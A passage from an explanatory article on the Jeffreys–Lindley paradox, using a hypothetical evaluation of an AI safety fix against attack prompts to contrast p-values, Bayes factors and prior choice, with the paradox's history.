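# When a significance test and a Bayes factor disagree about whether an AI safety fix works

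## One trial of a safety fix and two verdicts on it

The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox occurs when a significance test rejects the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect, while a Bayes factor for the same data supports that hypothesis. It is named after Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist who developed Bayes factor tests in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley, a statistician who described the conflict in a 1957 article. Lindley gave the example of a result that is significant at the 5% level but leaves a 95% probability that there is no effect. In *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) traced the conflict through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957.

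The conflict can arise whenever an AI developer tests a safety fix, which is a change to a model or system meant to lower its rate of unsafe behaviour. The fix might be extra training to refuse dangerous requests or a filter on the model's output. Evaluators run held-out trials, which are test cases nobody used in building the fix, and score each one as a failure or not. If the fix works, there should be fewer failures with it than without it. But chance alone often produces a difference, so someone has to judge whether the fix caused it.

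That judgement is hardest when trials are few, as they often are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised benchmarks for language models commonly have tens to hundreds of items per task because expert labels are expensive. One example is a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

Suppose evaluators have 400 held-out attacks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give help it should refuse. They run a random 200 on the model without the fix and the other 200 on the model with it. A successful attack counts as a failure of the model.

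| | Failures | No failure | Trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fix | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| With the fix | 17 | 183 | 200 | 8.5% |

The failure rate has dropped by 6.5 percentage points, or a little over two fifths of where it started. Does the fix work?

### The significance test

The test starts from the null hypothesis of no improvement (H0), under which the fix leaves the failure rate exactly unchanged. Statisticians call this a point null because it allows only one value for the change, zero.

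If H0 is true, all 400 trials share one failure rate, and the best estimate of it pools the two groups:

(30 + 17) / 400 = 0.1175

Next comes the standard error, which measures how large a gap chance typically opens between two groups of this size when their true rates are equal:

√(0.1175 × 0.8825 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.0322

The observed difference divided by its standard error is z:

z = 0.065 / 0.0322 = 2.02

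So the gap is about twice as large as the gap chance alone would typically produce. If H0 is true, z approximately follows a bell curve, more closely with more trials, and the probability of a value at least 2.02 away from zero is 0.044. This is the p-value, the probability under H0 of a result at least as extreme as the one seen. It is two-sided here, so it also counts gaps at least as large in which the model with the fix does worse.

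Analysts customarily reject H0 when the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold called the significance level, or alpha. The custom goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who noted that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.96, "or nearly 2", and found it a convenient cutoff. Our z of 2.02 is just above 1.96, so the result is statistically significant and the analyst rejects "no improvement".

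The result is barely significant. If one more attack had succeeded against the model with the fix, 18 instead of 17, z would have been 1.85 and the p-value 0.065. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that a test of this kind would not reject, runs from about 0.2 to 12.8 percentage points. So the data are compatible with a fix that removes most failures and with one that does almost nothing.

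The choice of significance test also matters. Fisher's exact test treats the total of 47 failures as fixed and calculates the probability that a random division of the 400 trials into two halves would split those failures at least as unevenly as 30 to 17. That probability is 0.062, which is not significant. Bowyer and colleagues regard this test as overly conservative, especially in small samples, and many statisticians would prefer the z-test here. Still, two competent analysts could apply different textbook tests to the same 400 outcomes and disagree about whether the result is significant, even if neither computes a Bayes factor.

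The calculation behind the p-value of 0.044 assumes that the fix does nothing, so the result cannot be read as a 4.4% chance that the fix does nothing. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a set of six principles from the American Statistical Association, explicitly rules out this reading and adds that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. The error persists even among trained statisticians. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every kind of group. In one of those studies, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly judged both whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

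Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set up testing as a rule for making decisions, with alpha fixed before the data came in. Alpha limits how often the rule will reject H0 over many uses in which H0 is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that alpha is not the chance that this particular rejection is a mistake.

The share of rejections that are mistakes can be much higher than the long-run error rate under H0. Suppose analysts test 1,000 fixes, each on 200 trials a side, and 900 of the fixes do nothing while the other 100 cut the failure rate from 15% to 8.5%. With alpha at 0.05, the analysts will reject H0 for about 45 of the useless fixes. They will also reject it for about 50 of the 100 that work, since a test of this size detects such a drop only about half the time. Nearly half of all the rejections are then mistakes,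 although the error rate under H0 is 5%, as designed.

A p-value tests H0 together with every other assumption behind the calculation, including that the trials are independent and that nobody picked this analysis because it came out significant. If the 200 attacks in each group were really 20 attacks with ten rewordings each, rewordings of the same attack would tend to have similar outcomes, and the standard error of 0.0322 would probably be too small. The rest of the example assumes that the trials are independent.

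### The Bayes factor

Unlike the significance test, a Bayes factor takes into account how well an alternative to H0 explains the data. It is the probability of the data under H0 divided by their probability under the alternative, H1. This ratio is written BF01, and values above 1 favour H0. Its inverse is written BF10.

H1, the hypothesis that the fix changed the failure rate, does not by itself give the data a probability, because a change from 15% to 14% and a change from 90% to 2% predict very different counts. H1 therefore needs a prior, which is a probability distribution, chosen before seeing the data, over the failure rates that might hold if the fix has an effect.

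The probability of the data under H1 is an average over all possible pairs of failure rates, weighted by the prior. For each pair, such as 20% without the fix and 10% with it, we calculate the probability of seeing exactly 30 and 17 failures. Pairs close to 15% and 8.5% make these counts fairly probable. A pair such as 60% and 20% makes them almost impossible, so the more weight the prior gives such pairs, the lower the average. The probability of the data under H0 is a similar average over the possible values of the single rate that both groups share.

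As a formula, for each hypothesis H:

P(data | H) = ∫ P(data | rates) × prior(rates | H) d(rates)

and BF01 = P(data | H0) / P(data | H1).

A common default is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under H0 it applies to the one shared rate. Under H1 it applies to each of the two rates separately, so that knowing one rate gives no hint about the other. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, describe this kind of set-up, with independent priors on the two rates, as the more popular of the two main Bayesian tests for comparing proportions. (The other can give a quite different answer when both rates are low, so the prior is not a technicality.)

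The uniform prior lets us do the sums without calculus. Under H1, every possible count of failures in a group, from 0 to 200, is equally likely. There are 201 × 201 = 40,401 possible pairs of counts, so the pair we saw, 30 and 17, has probability 1 in 40,401. Under H0, the total number of failures is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400, so a total of 47 has probability 1 in 401. Given that total, a split of exactly 30 and 17 has probability 0.0163. Multiplying the two gives the pair a probability of about 1 in 24,560 under H0.

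Both numbers are tiny, as the probability of any exact outcome will be. Only their ratio matters:

BF01 = 40,401 / 24,560 ≈ 1.645

Jeffreys published the general formula in 1935, in the first of the articles that Wagenmakers and Ly go through. Write a and b for the failures and non-failures without the fix, and c and d for those with it:

BF01 = (a+c)! (b+d)! (a+b+1)! (c+d+1)! / [a! b! c! d! (a+b+c+d+1)!]

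Putting in 30, 170, 17 and 183 gives 1.645 again. Under this prior, the data are about 1.6 times as probable if the fix changed nothing as if it changed something.

Although the gap was twice its standard error, the Bayes factor does not favour a change, because it averages over all the rates that H1 allows. The counts are nearly eight times as probable with the best-fitting rates, 15% and 8.5%, as with a single rate of 11.75%. But nobody predicted those two rates in advance. Under the uniform prior, H1 allows any two rates, most of them nowhere near the ones observed, and including them in the average removes the advantage of nearly eight to one.

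Jeffreys also gave an approximation for large samples in which the z of the significance test appears directly. For these counts it reads

BF01 ≈ 12.39 × exp(−z²/2) = 12.39 × 0.130 = 1.62

The exponential term shrinks as z grows, so a larger z counts against H0, as it does in the significance test. The multiplier of 12.39 counts in favour of H0 and has no counterpart in the p-value. It depends on the pooled failure rate and the number of trials, and the paradox arises because it grows as trials accumulate.

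A Bayes factor is still not the probability of a hypothesis. To get that, one must also say how plausible H0 was beforehand. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, put the rule in one line: posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. With even prior odds, a 50% chance that the fix does nothing, the posterior probability of H0 is

1.645 / (1 + 1.645) = 0.62

Someone who initially gave "no change" (H0) a 20% chance should now give it 29%, and a sceptic who started at 80% should now be at 87%. The Bayes factor is the same in both cases, and it raises everyone's probability of H0 a little.

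A Bayes factor of 1.6 is weak evidence on two published scales. For evidence against a null hypothesis, Kass and Raftery call a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 positive, 20 to 150 strong and anything higher very strong. They note that a Bayes factor can also measure evidence in favour of the null. Dablander and colleagues call values up to 3 weak, up to 10 moderate and above 10 strong, but warn that the scale is continuous.

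### Where the two verdicts leave the evaluator

So the significance test rejects "no improvement", while the Bayes factor slightly favours it. Both calculations are correct, and both use the same four counts.

The conflict here is mild. The Bayes factor would barely change the view of a reader who started out undecided, and Wasserstein and Lazar count a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, as only weak evidence against the null. The 400 trials have therefore not settled whether the fix works. Later sections cover when the conflict becomes strong, with a clearly significant p-value and a large Bayes factor for "no improvement".

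A Bayesian analysis can also favor the fix. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison of two models that uses the same uniform priors on the two failure rates but sets aside no probability for the rates being exactly equal. For our counts, it gives a probability of about 0.98 that the model with the fix has the lower failure rate. This does not contradict the figure of 0.62, because the two probabilities measure different things. The 0.98 is the probability that the fix lowers the failure rate, assuming the rates differ. The 0.62 is the probability that the rates are equal, after giving that possibility half of the prior probability.

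The team that built the fix still has to decide whether to put it into use, and whether the p-value, the Bayes factor or neither should determine that decision. The team could honestly report that the fix significantly reduced successful attacks (p = 0.044) or that the data slightly favour the view that it made no difference (BF01 = 1.6). A manager who reads the first summary will probably deploy the fix, and one who reads the second may well send it back. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against basing a decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. A threshold for Bayes factors would be open to much the same complaint, since neither number reflects what a successful attack costs or what the fix costs to run.

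## Mathematical results on why the verdicts separate as trials accumulate

The disagreement over the 400 attacks was slight. If the evaluators had run 40,000 attacks and got the same z, the p-value would still be 0.044, but the Bayes factor in favour of no change would be about 16 instead of 1.6. The algebra is easiest to follow for an average of repeated measurements, and counts of failures follow the same pattern.

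### The formula for an average

Suppose we take n measurements of some quantity. Each varies around an unknown true mean θ with a standard deviation σ that we already know. H0 puts θ at exactly zero. The average of the measurements, x̄, has a standard error of σ/√n, so

z = x̄ / (σ/√n)

H1 needs a prior on θ. A convenient choice is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation tσ, where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement and t is the prior scale. With t = 1, typical effects under H1 are about as large as the scatter between single measurements, and with t = 0.1 they are a tenth of that.

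Each hypothesis predicts a bell curve for x̄ centred on zero. Under H0, the variance is σ²/n, which is sampling error alone. Under H1, it is σ²/n + t²σ², because the true mean is also uncertain. The Bayes factor is the height of the H0 curve at the observed x̄ divided by the height of the H1 curve there. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) presents it this way for t = 1.

The height of a bell curve with variance v at the point x̄ is exp(−x̄²/2v) / √(2πv). Dividing one height by the other leaves two factors. The square roots give √(1 + nt²), which is how many times wider the H1 curve is. The exponentials combine into a single term in z:

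BF01 = √(1 + nt²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nt²/(1 + nt²))

Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, has the same expression with t = 1.

If z stays at 1.96, which gives a p-value of 0.05, and t stays at 1 while n grows, the fraction nt²/(1 + nt²) is 0.91 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 100. After that the exponential barely changes, while the square root keeps growing.

| n | Observed effect (in units of σ) | Square root | Exponential | BF01 |
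|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.174 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 10.0 | 0.149 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 31.6 | 0.147 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 100 | 0.147 | 14.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 316 | 0.146 | 46.3 |

The results in the first and last rows have the same p-value, but a reader who starts with even odds should give H0 a probability of 37% after the first and 98% after the last.

With a smaller p-value, the verdicts still conflict, but only at a larger n. The exponential never falls below exp(−z²/2), while the square root grows without limit as n increases, so for any fixed z the Bayes factor eventually favors the null hypothesis. At z = 5, a standard that particle physicists use for discoveries, this happens at about 72 billion measurements if t = 1.

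The bell-shaped prior is not essential either. Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, derives an approximation for any prior that varies slowly near the observed effect. In our notation it is

BF01 ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2) / (√(2π) × σ × g)

where g is the height of the prior at the observed effect. The shape of the prior enters only through g, and the √n remains.

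### Why the alternative loses ground

The observed effect has to shrink as n grows if z is to stay at 1.96, as the second column of the table shows. All of these results are equally surprising under H0, since an average then lands at least 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time at any sample size, but they become more surprising under H1 as n grows.

An effect size allowed by H1 makes the observed average more probable than an effect of zero does only if it is closer to x̄ than zero is, which means it lies between zero and 2x̄. With t = 1, the prior gives this range 15% of its probability when n is 100, 1.6% when n is 10,000 and 0.16% when n is a million. Even the best value in the range, an effect of exactly x̄, makes the data only exp(1.96²/2) = 6.8 times as probable as zero does, at every n. So as n grows, a smaller share of the prior predicts the data better than zero does, by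 at most the same factor, and nearly all the rest lies many standard errors from the observed average and predicts it badly.

The verdicts do not separate if an analyst compares H0 only with the best-fitting effect. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, points out that this comparison gives a ratio of exp(−z²/2), which agrees with the p-value regardless of sample size. But some effect always fits at least as well as zero, so this comparison can never favour H0. Wagenmakers and Ly call the best-fitting value cherry-picked and show that Jeffreys thought of the √n term as the correction for this, which he called an allowance for selection.

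Jeffreys gave a short version of the argument in 1936. Suppose that an effect, if there is one, could lie anywhere in a range of length m, and that we measure it with standard error s. Take a very short stretch of length w around the value we observed. If there is a real effect, the probability of an estimate in that stretch is w/m. If there is none, it is w × exp(−z²/2) / (s√(2π)). Dividing the second by the first gives

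BF01 = (m/s) × exp(−z²/2) / √(2π)

The fraction m/s is the number of standard errors that fit into the range, which is roughly the number of effect sizes the experiment could distinguish. A hundred times as many measurements make s ten times smaller, so there are ten times as many values from which to pick the best one afterwards. Jeffreys wrote that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" for a real effect that could have been anywhere in the range to fall just in the stretch near zero. An estimate two standard errors from zero is also a coincidence under H0, but with enough data it is the smaller coincidence.

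His second argument concerns what should happen when the data agree with H0. Five heads in ten tosses is weak evidence that a coin is fair, and 500 heads in 1,000 is much stronger evidence. In the formula for an average, BF01 at z = 0 is √(1 + nt²), so perfect agreement with H0 counts for more as n grows. But a larger z is then needed to bring the Bayes factor back down to 1, so anyone who wants large samples to be able to support "no effect" has to accept that this break-even z increases with n.

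Both arguments rely on a prior, and a reader who distrusts priors may suspect that the prior alone produces the result. The statistician Jack Good had an example for such readers, which Wagenmakers and Ly retell with numbers. A student names any specific bias for a coin, say 57% heads. The coin is then tossed enough times that 51% heads gives a p-value of 0.01, which takes 16,700 tosses with 8,517 heads. The significance test rejects the fair coin, yet 51% is much closer to 50% than to 57%, and these tosses are more than 10⁵¹ times as probable with a fair coin as with the student's.

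A guess of 51% would have been better, but only the tosses themselves suggested it, which is the selection that Jeffreys had in mind. If the student names a bias before the tosses, the fair coin will still fit better at the same p-value once n is large enough. After 16,700 tosses, only biases between 50% and about 52% fit better than a fair coin, and more tosses at the same p-value would narrow that range further. With a prior that treats every bias from 0 to 100% as equally likely, BF01 is about 3.7 in favour of the fair coin.

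### The safety fix with more attacks

Counts of failures behave in the same way. Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, worked out the Bayes factor for two proportions by integrating over uniform priors. With a failures and b non-failures in one group, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over all rates p from 0 to 1 is a! b! / (a+b+1)!. Under H1 each group has its own rate, so the probability of the data is proportional to

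[a! b! / (a+b+1)!] × [c! d! / (c+d+1)!]

Under H0 the groups share one rate, so their counts pool:

(a+c)! (b+d)! / (a+b+c+d+1)!

The second expression divided by the first is the exact formula that gave 1.645 for the 400 attacks. For large counts Jeffreys approximated it by

BF01 ≈ √[(a+b+c+d)(a+b)(c+d) / (2π(a+c)(b+d))] × exp(−z²/2)

If both groups have k trials and the pooled failure rate is r, the square root simplifies to √(k / (4πr(1 − r))). This is the multiplier that equaled 12.39 in the first example, and it grows with the square root of k.

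Two larger hypothetical evaluations reach almost the same z. In one, 256 of 2,000 attacks succeed without the fix and 215 of 2,000 with it. In the other, 2,415 of 20,000 succeed without the fix and 2,285 of 20,000 with it. The Bayes factors below come from the exact formula.

| Attacks per version | Failures without / with the fix | Gap (percentage points) | z | p-value | Multiplier | BF01 | Probability of H0 from even odds |
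|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 / 17 | 6.5 | 2.02 | 0.044 | 12.4 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 256 / 215 | 2.05 | 2.01 | 0.044 | 39.1 | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 2,415 / 2,285 | 0.65 | 2.02 | 0.044 | 123.9 | 16.2 | 0.94 |

On Dablander and colleagues' scale, the support for "no change" goes from weak to moderate to strong.

The three results would also mean different things for a deployment. In the last row, the fix stops about one attack in 150. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.02 to 1.3 percentage points, and even the top of that range would be a modest improvement on a failure rate of 12%. In the first row, the interval extends to 12.8 points. The p-value, which is the same in all three rows, does not show this difference, but an analyst could see it from the intervals without computing a Bayes factor.

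The Bayes factor supports neither hypothesis over the other when z is 2.24 with 200 attacks per version, 2.71 with 2,000 and 3.10 with 20,000. Jeffreys printed a similar table for groups in which about half the cases have the property being tested. Converted into z, his break-even point rises from 1.6 with 40 cases per group to 3.2 with 100,000. He concluded that a difference does not become significant at "any constant multiple of its standard error", though he noted that the multiple changes slowly.

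Like the p-value, the Bayesian probability that the fix lowers the failure rate, assuming the two rates differ, is nearly constant. It is about 0.98 in all three rows because it depends almost entirely on z. Wagenmakers and Ly constructed a similar case for a test of a single average, using samples of 20, 82 and 332 observations chosen so that the probability of a negative effect, assuming there was an effect, was always 2%. The Bayes factor was 2 to 1 for an effect with 20 observations, even with 82, and 2 to 1 against with 332. The conflict can therefore also arise between two Bayesian measures.

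The rows of the table are three separate imagined evaluations. In a single evaluation, z would normally change as trials accumulated. Robert makes this a main objection to calling the result a paradox. If H0 is true, z keeps varying around zero and every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If there is a real effect, z grows without limit, and the p-value and BF01 both go to zero. If the fix cuts failures from 15% to 8.5%, for example, then with 2,000 attacks per version z would typically be about 6.4 and BF01 less than one in ten million, so both methods would clearly favor a real effect.

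Robert is right about a single growing sample, but a large evaluation can still end with z near 2. This happens by chance when a fix does nothing, and more often when its effect is tiny. It also happens when a team keeps adding attacks until the result is significant. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, noted that an experimenter who does this will reach any chosen significance level sooner or later, even if H0 is true. When H0 is true, this tends to take many trials, and with so large a sample the Bayes factor tends to favour H0.

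### Lindley's formula and Bartlett's correction

Lindley's main example was the average of normal measurements with known variance. He gave the null value θ0 a prior probability c and spread the rest evenly over an interval of length I around it. Then he supposed that x̄ was only just significant, at θ0 + λσ/√n, where λ is 1.96 for the 5% level. His posterior probability for H0 was

P(H0 | x̄) = c·exp(−λ²/2) / [c·exp(−λ²/2) + (1 − c)·σ·√(2π/n)]

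As n grows, the last term in the denominator vanishes and the probability goes to 1, for any c above zero and any significance level. So there is always a sample size at which a result is significant at the 5% level while H0 has a probability of 95%.

In Lindley's table, with c = ½ and σ = 1, the probability of H0 after a result just significant at the 5% level is 0.16 for n = 10, 0.50 for n = 300 and 0.85 for n = 10,000. The same p-value therefore counts against H0 in a small experiment and in its favor in a large one. Lindley objected that people treat the 5% level as a fixed measure of doubt, even though the doubt it justifies changes with n.

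Lindley traced the disagreement to the difference between an area and a height. A p-value is an area under the curve that H0 predicts, and at fixed z this area does not change. The Bayesian calculation uses the curve's height at the observed result, which increases with √n because the curve for x̄ becomes narrower and taller. He credited the statistician George Barnard with suggesting this reading.

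Lindley thought the prior must put a lump of probability on the null value. Wagenmakers and Ly disagree, and argue that the prior under H0 need only be more concentrated around zero than the prior under H1. Cousins similarly allows the lump to spread over a small interval, as long as it is much narrower than the standard error.

The formula contained a mistake. A uniform prior over an interval of length I has height 1/I, and Lindley had left that factor out. The statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed this out the same year. With the correction, the last term in the denominator becomes (1 − c)·σ·√(2π/n) / I, and the Bayes factor is

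BF01 = (I/σ) × √(n/2π) × exp(−λ²/2)

This is Jeffreys's expression from 1936 with I in place of m. According to an editorial note that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, Lindley agreed and apologised, and his argument and numerical examples survived. (If the interval has length 1, the missing factor is 1.)

Bartlett's correction also showed that the answer depends on I, which the analyst has to choose. If the analyst expresses complete ignorance by letting the interval stretch to infinity, H0 has a posterior probability of 1 whatever the data. Bartlett called this a "silly answer". Jeffreys had met the same difficulty in 1935, when he wrote that if we know nothing about the possible range of a difference, no number of observations will let us infer that a difference exists.

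### More data or a vaguer prior

At a given z, collecting more data with a fixed prior therefore pushes the Bayes factor towards H0, and so does widening the prior with fixed data. The two have identical effects because n and t appear in the formula for an average only as nt². Going from 100 to 10,000 measurements with t = 1 raises BF01 from 1.5 to 14.7, as does keeping the 100 measurements and widening the prior from t = 1 to t = 10. Robert calls the two readings mathematically equivalent, and Shafer (1982) had already stated the paradox in terms of the ratio of the prior variance to the sampling variance, which covers both.

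Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, argues that statisticians have confused the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which concerns what happens as the sample grows, with an effect he calls Bartlett's Anomaly. He mainly criticizes a 1993 paper by Robert, which defined the paradox as the acceptance of any point null when the prior variance goes to infinity. Lovric says this is Bartlett's Anomaly, and as evidence he cites Lindley's equation, which has no term for the width of the prior.

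That evidence is weaker than it looks, since the term was missing by mistake. But Lovric is right that Lindley held the prior fixed and varied n. Berger and Sellke (1987) describe the paradox the same way, with a fixed prior, a fixed p-value and a growing sample.

The distinction matters in practice because an analyst can narrow a vague prior. In the example with 40,000 attacks, the uniform prior treats a change of 50 points as entirely possible, which few people would expect of a minor filter. If the team had instead said in advance that any change would typically be about one percentage point, and had used a bell-shaped prior on the difference with that standard deviation, BF01 would be about 0.5, which slightly favours a change. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves for the normal case that every result significant at the 5% level has a prior scale at which the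 Bayes factor switches from favouring a change to favouring no change.

A narrower prior delays the effect of more data but does not remove it. If the team ran a hundred times as many attacks and got the same z, the observed gap would be 0.065 points and the one-point prior would give a BF01 of about 4.

Fowlie looked for a prior that would make the Bayes factor independent of n. The only candidate has a density proportional to 1/|θ|, which treats all orders of magnitude alike, but its total probability is infinite. Cutting it off at a smallest and a largest effect makes it usable. The Bayes factor then stays roughly level as n grows, until the observed effect approaches the lower cutoff, and then moves towards H0 as before. If the range between the cutoffs is wide enough, the Bayes factor can stay roughly level for every sample size that a real experiment would reach. The analyst also has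 to specify the smallest effect worth considering.

Bartlett instead proposed shrinking the prior scale in proportion to 1/√n, arguing that researchers who expect a small effect plan a large sample. Then nt² is constant, and a given z always yields the same Bayes factor. Wagenmakers and Ly object that H0 could never gain strong support under this rule, because H1 would grow more like H0 as the data accumulated. They add that samples are often large for reasons unrelated to the expected effect, such as funding or ease of collection. This second objection has some force for AI evaluations, where a team with a script that generates attack prompts may run 20,000 of them because each one costs little.

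### Who found it first

Lindley's 1957 article made the conflict famous. In it, he acknowledged that Jeffreys had noticed the difference before, but thought Jeffreys had not emphasised it. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Lindley gave Jeffreys much too little credit. Jeffreys's 1935 article contains the formula, the growing multiplier and the statement that no constant multiple of the standard error works as a threshold. In 1936 Jeffreys described the conflict itself. He wrote that with 100,000 observations, the usual rule would accept coefficients between 2 and 3.33 standard errors from zero as genuine, although the observations "render them less probable than before".

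Lindley later came to much the same view, describing the paradox in an obituary of Jeffreys as "erroneously associated with my name". He had attended Jeffreys's lectures in Cambridge in 1947 without appreciating the point, and partly excused this by saying that Jeffreys was a bad lecturer.

Jeffreys expected opposite decisions to be very rare, while Lindley considered the conflict serious and systematic. Wagenmakers and Ly trace this difference to what each man compared. Jeffreys compared a p-value of 0.05 with a Bayes factor of 1, and these thresholds are close for moderate samples. Lindley compared the p-value with the posterior probability of H0, and the two can be far apart. Lovric agrees with Lindley and considers Jeffreys too optimistic now that datasets with millions of observations are routine.

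With 2,000 attacks per version and uniform priors, the significance test rejects H0 while the Bayes factor favours it whenever z is between 1.96 and 2.71 in either direction. If the fix does nothing, this happens in only about 4% of evaluations, which fits Jeffreys's description of the conflict as rare. But the significance test rejects a true H0 in only 5% of evaluations, so the Bayes factor would favour H0 in more than four out of five of those false alarms.

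## Calculations for tests of tens to thousands of trials

Few safety evaluations run 20,000 attacks on each version of a model. With tens or hundreds of trials, the multiplier in the Bayes factor is still fairly small, and a just-significant result can usually support "no change" only weakly. At these sizes, the choice of prior and the failure rate matter at least as much as the number of trials.

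### The p-value at which the Bayes factor is neutral

Jeffreys's 1935 table of break-even points, reprinted by Wagenmakers and Ly, applies to tests in which about half the trials fail. For each group size, it gives the highest possible BF01, which occurs when the groups have the same failure rate, and the difference between the groups at which BF01 falls to 1. The gaps, z-values and p-values below are calculated from those differences.

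| Trials per version | Gap at which BF01 = 1 (percentage points) | z | p-value | Highest possible BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.9 | 1.60 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 13.2 | 1.87 | 0.06 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 10.2 | 2.04 | 0.04 | 8.0 |
| 400 | 7.7 | 2.17 | 0.03 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.40 | 0.016 | 17.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.84 | 0.005 | 56.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | 3.23 | 0.001 | 178 |

With 40 trials per version, the test and the Bayes factor can disagree in the opposite direction from the paradox. A p-value of 0.08 is not significant at the 5% level, yet the Bayes factor slightly favours a change. The p-value above which the Bayes factor favours H0 falls as the number of trials grows, reaching 0.05 somewhere between 100 and 200 trials. With 1,000 trials, any p-value between 0.016 and 0.05 is significant while the Bayes factor favours H0. A useless fix has about a 3% chance of producing this disagreement,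 compared with about 1% at 200 trials.

Support for H0 is slight even inside the band. At a p-value of exactly 0.05, BF01 is 1.2 with 200 trials per version and 2.6 with 1,000. Both values count as weak evidence for H0 on the scale Dablander and colleagues use.

Most safety tests have failure rates well below 50%. At those rates, with uniform priors, the Bayes factor favors a change only if the p-value is smaller, because the multiplier grows as failures become rarer. With 200 trials per version, the neutral p-value is 0.041 when half the trials fail, 0.025 when 12% do and about 0.016 when 5% do. The original 400 attacks had a pooled failure rate of 12% and a p-value of 0.044, which is above 0.025, so the Bayes factor favored "no change".

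For a quick check without factorials, there is a rule of thumb in Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*. For p-values below 0.10,

BF01 ≈ 3 × p × √n

where n is the effective sample size. The rule assumes a unit-information prior, which carries about as much information as a single observation. In the formula for an average, this is the bell curve with t = 1. When comparing two averages, analysts usually take the effective sample size to be the product of the group sizes divided by their sum, which is 100 for two groups of 200. The rule then gives 3 × 0.044 × 10 = 1.3 for the original attacks, not far from the 1.6 that the uniform priors gave.

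Aust and colleagues checked this kind of approximation, with the multiplier adjusted to the prior in use, against 704 published t-tests and 39 published comparisons of proportions. For the t-tests, it was off by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples. Jeffreys thought an error of that size would seldom matter, but it could matter for the original attacks, where the Bayes factor is so close to 1 that even a small error could move it to the other side of 1.

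Under the same prior, BF01 cannot rise much above √n, even if the two groups have identical results. A pilot study with 20 attacks per version has an effective sample size of 10, so it can favour "no change" by about 3 to 1 at most. A team that finds no significant difference in such a pilot has learned little about whether the fix works.

Smaller p-values also become weaker evidence against H0 as the sample grows, but they still leave H0 less probable than larger p-values do. Berger and Sellke's *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (1987) tabulates the probability of H0 under a unit-information prior and even prior odds. A p-value of 0.01 gives H0 a probability of 22% after 50 observations and 53% after 1,000. For a p-value of 0.001, the figures are 3% and 12%.

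### How many trials a strong conflict needs

Lindley's original example contrasted a 5% significance level with a 95% probability of H0. That probability requires a BF01 of 19 from even prior odds, a much starker disagreement than a Bayes factor of 2. Lovric calculated that this takes 16,816 observations under the unit-information prior and 105,685 under Lindley's own prior, which is uniform over an interval one standard deviation long.

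The uniform prior is √(2π) times as high near zero as the bell curve, so it gives small effects more probability. To compensate, n has to grow by the square of √(2π), which makes the second number 2π times as large as the first.

Lovric also calculated how many observations would give a p-value of 0.01 together with a 99% probability of H0. His table lists 2,195,961 under the unit-information prior, which appears to be an error. His formula gives about 7.46 million, which is consistent with the ratio of 2π in the other rows.

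For failure counts, the number of trials needed for this disagreement depends heavily on how common failures are. With uniform priors on the two rates, a p-value of 0.05 and a BF01 of 19 occur together at about 53,000 trials per version if half the trials fail, about 22,000 if 12% fail, and about 2,100 if 1% fail.

That last case can occur in an ordinary evaluation. Suppose 28 of 2,100 attacks succeed without the fix and 14 of 2,100 succeed with it. There are half as many failures with the fix, and the z-test gives a p-value of 0.03. But the uniform priors give a BF01 of about 12, which is strong support for "no change" on Dablander and colleagues' scale. An evaluator should be suspicious of this Bayes factor, because a prior better suited to rare failures makes it favor a change instead.

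### How the width of the prior decides the side

Write k for the product nt² in the formula for an average (in the previous section the letter stood for the number of trials per version). Its square root is the standard deviation of the prior measured in standard errors of the estimate. The Bayes factor becomes

BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k)))

When k is zero, H1 allows only an effect of zero, so it makes the same predictions as H0 and BF01 is 1. If z is above 1, widening the prior at first adds effects that fit the data better, and BF01 falls to its lowest value at k = z² − 1. Beyond that point, widening the prior mostly adds effects that are too large, so BF01 rises past 1 and keeps growing.

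The scale at which it passes 1 is the flip point. Setting BF01 to 1 and taking logarithms gives Lovric's equation for it:

(1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z²k

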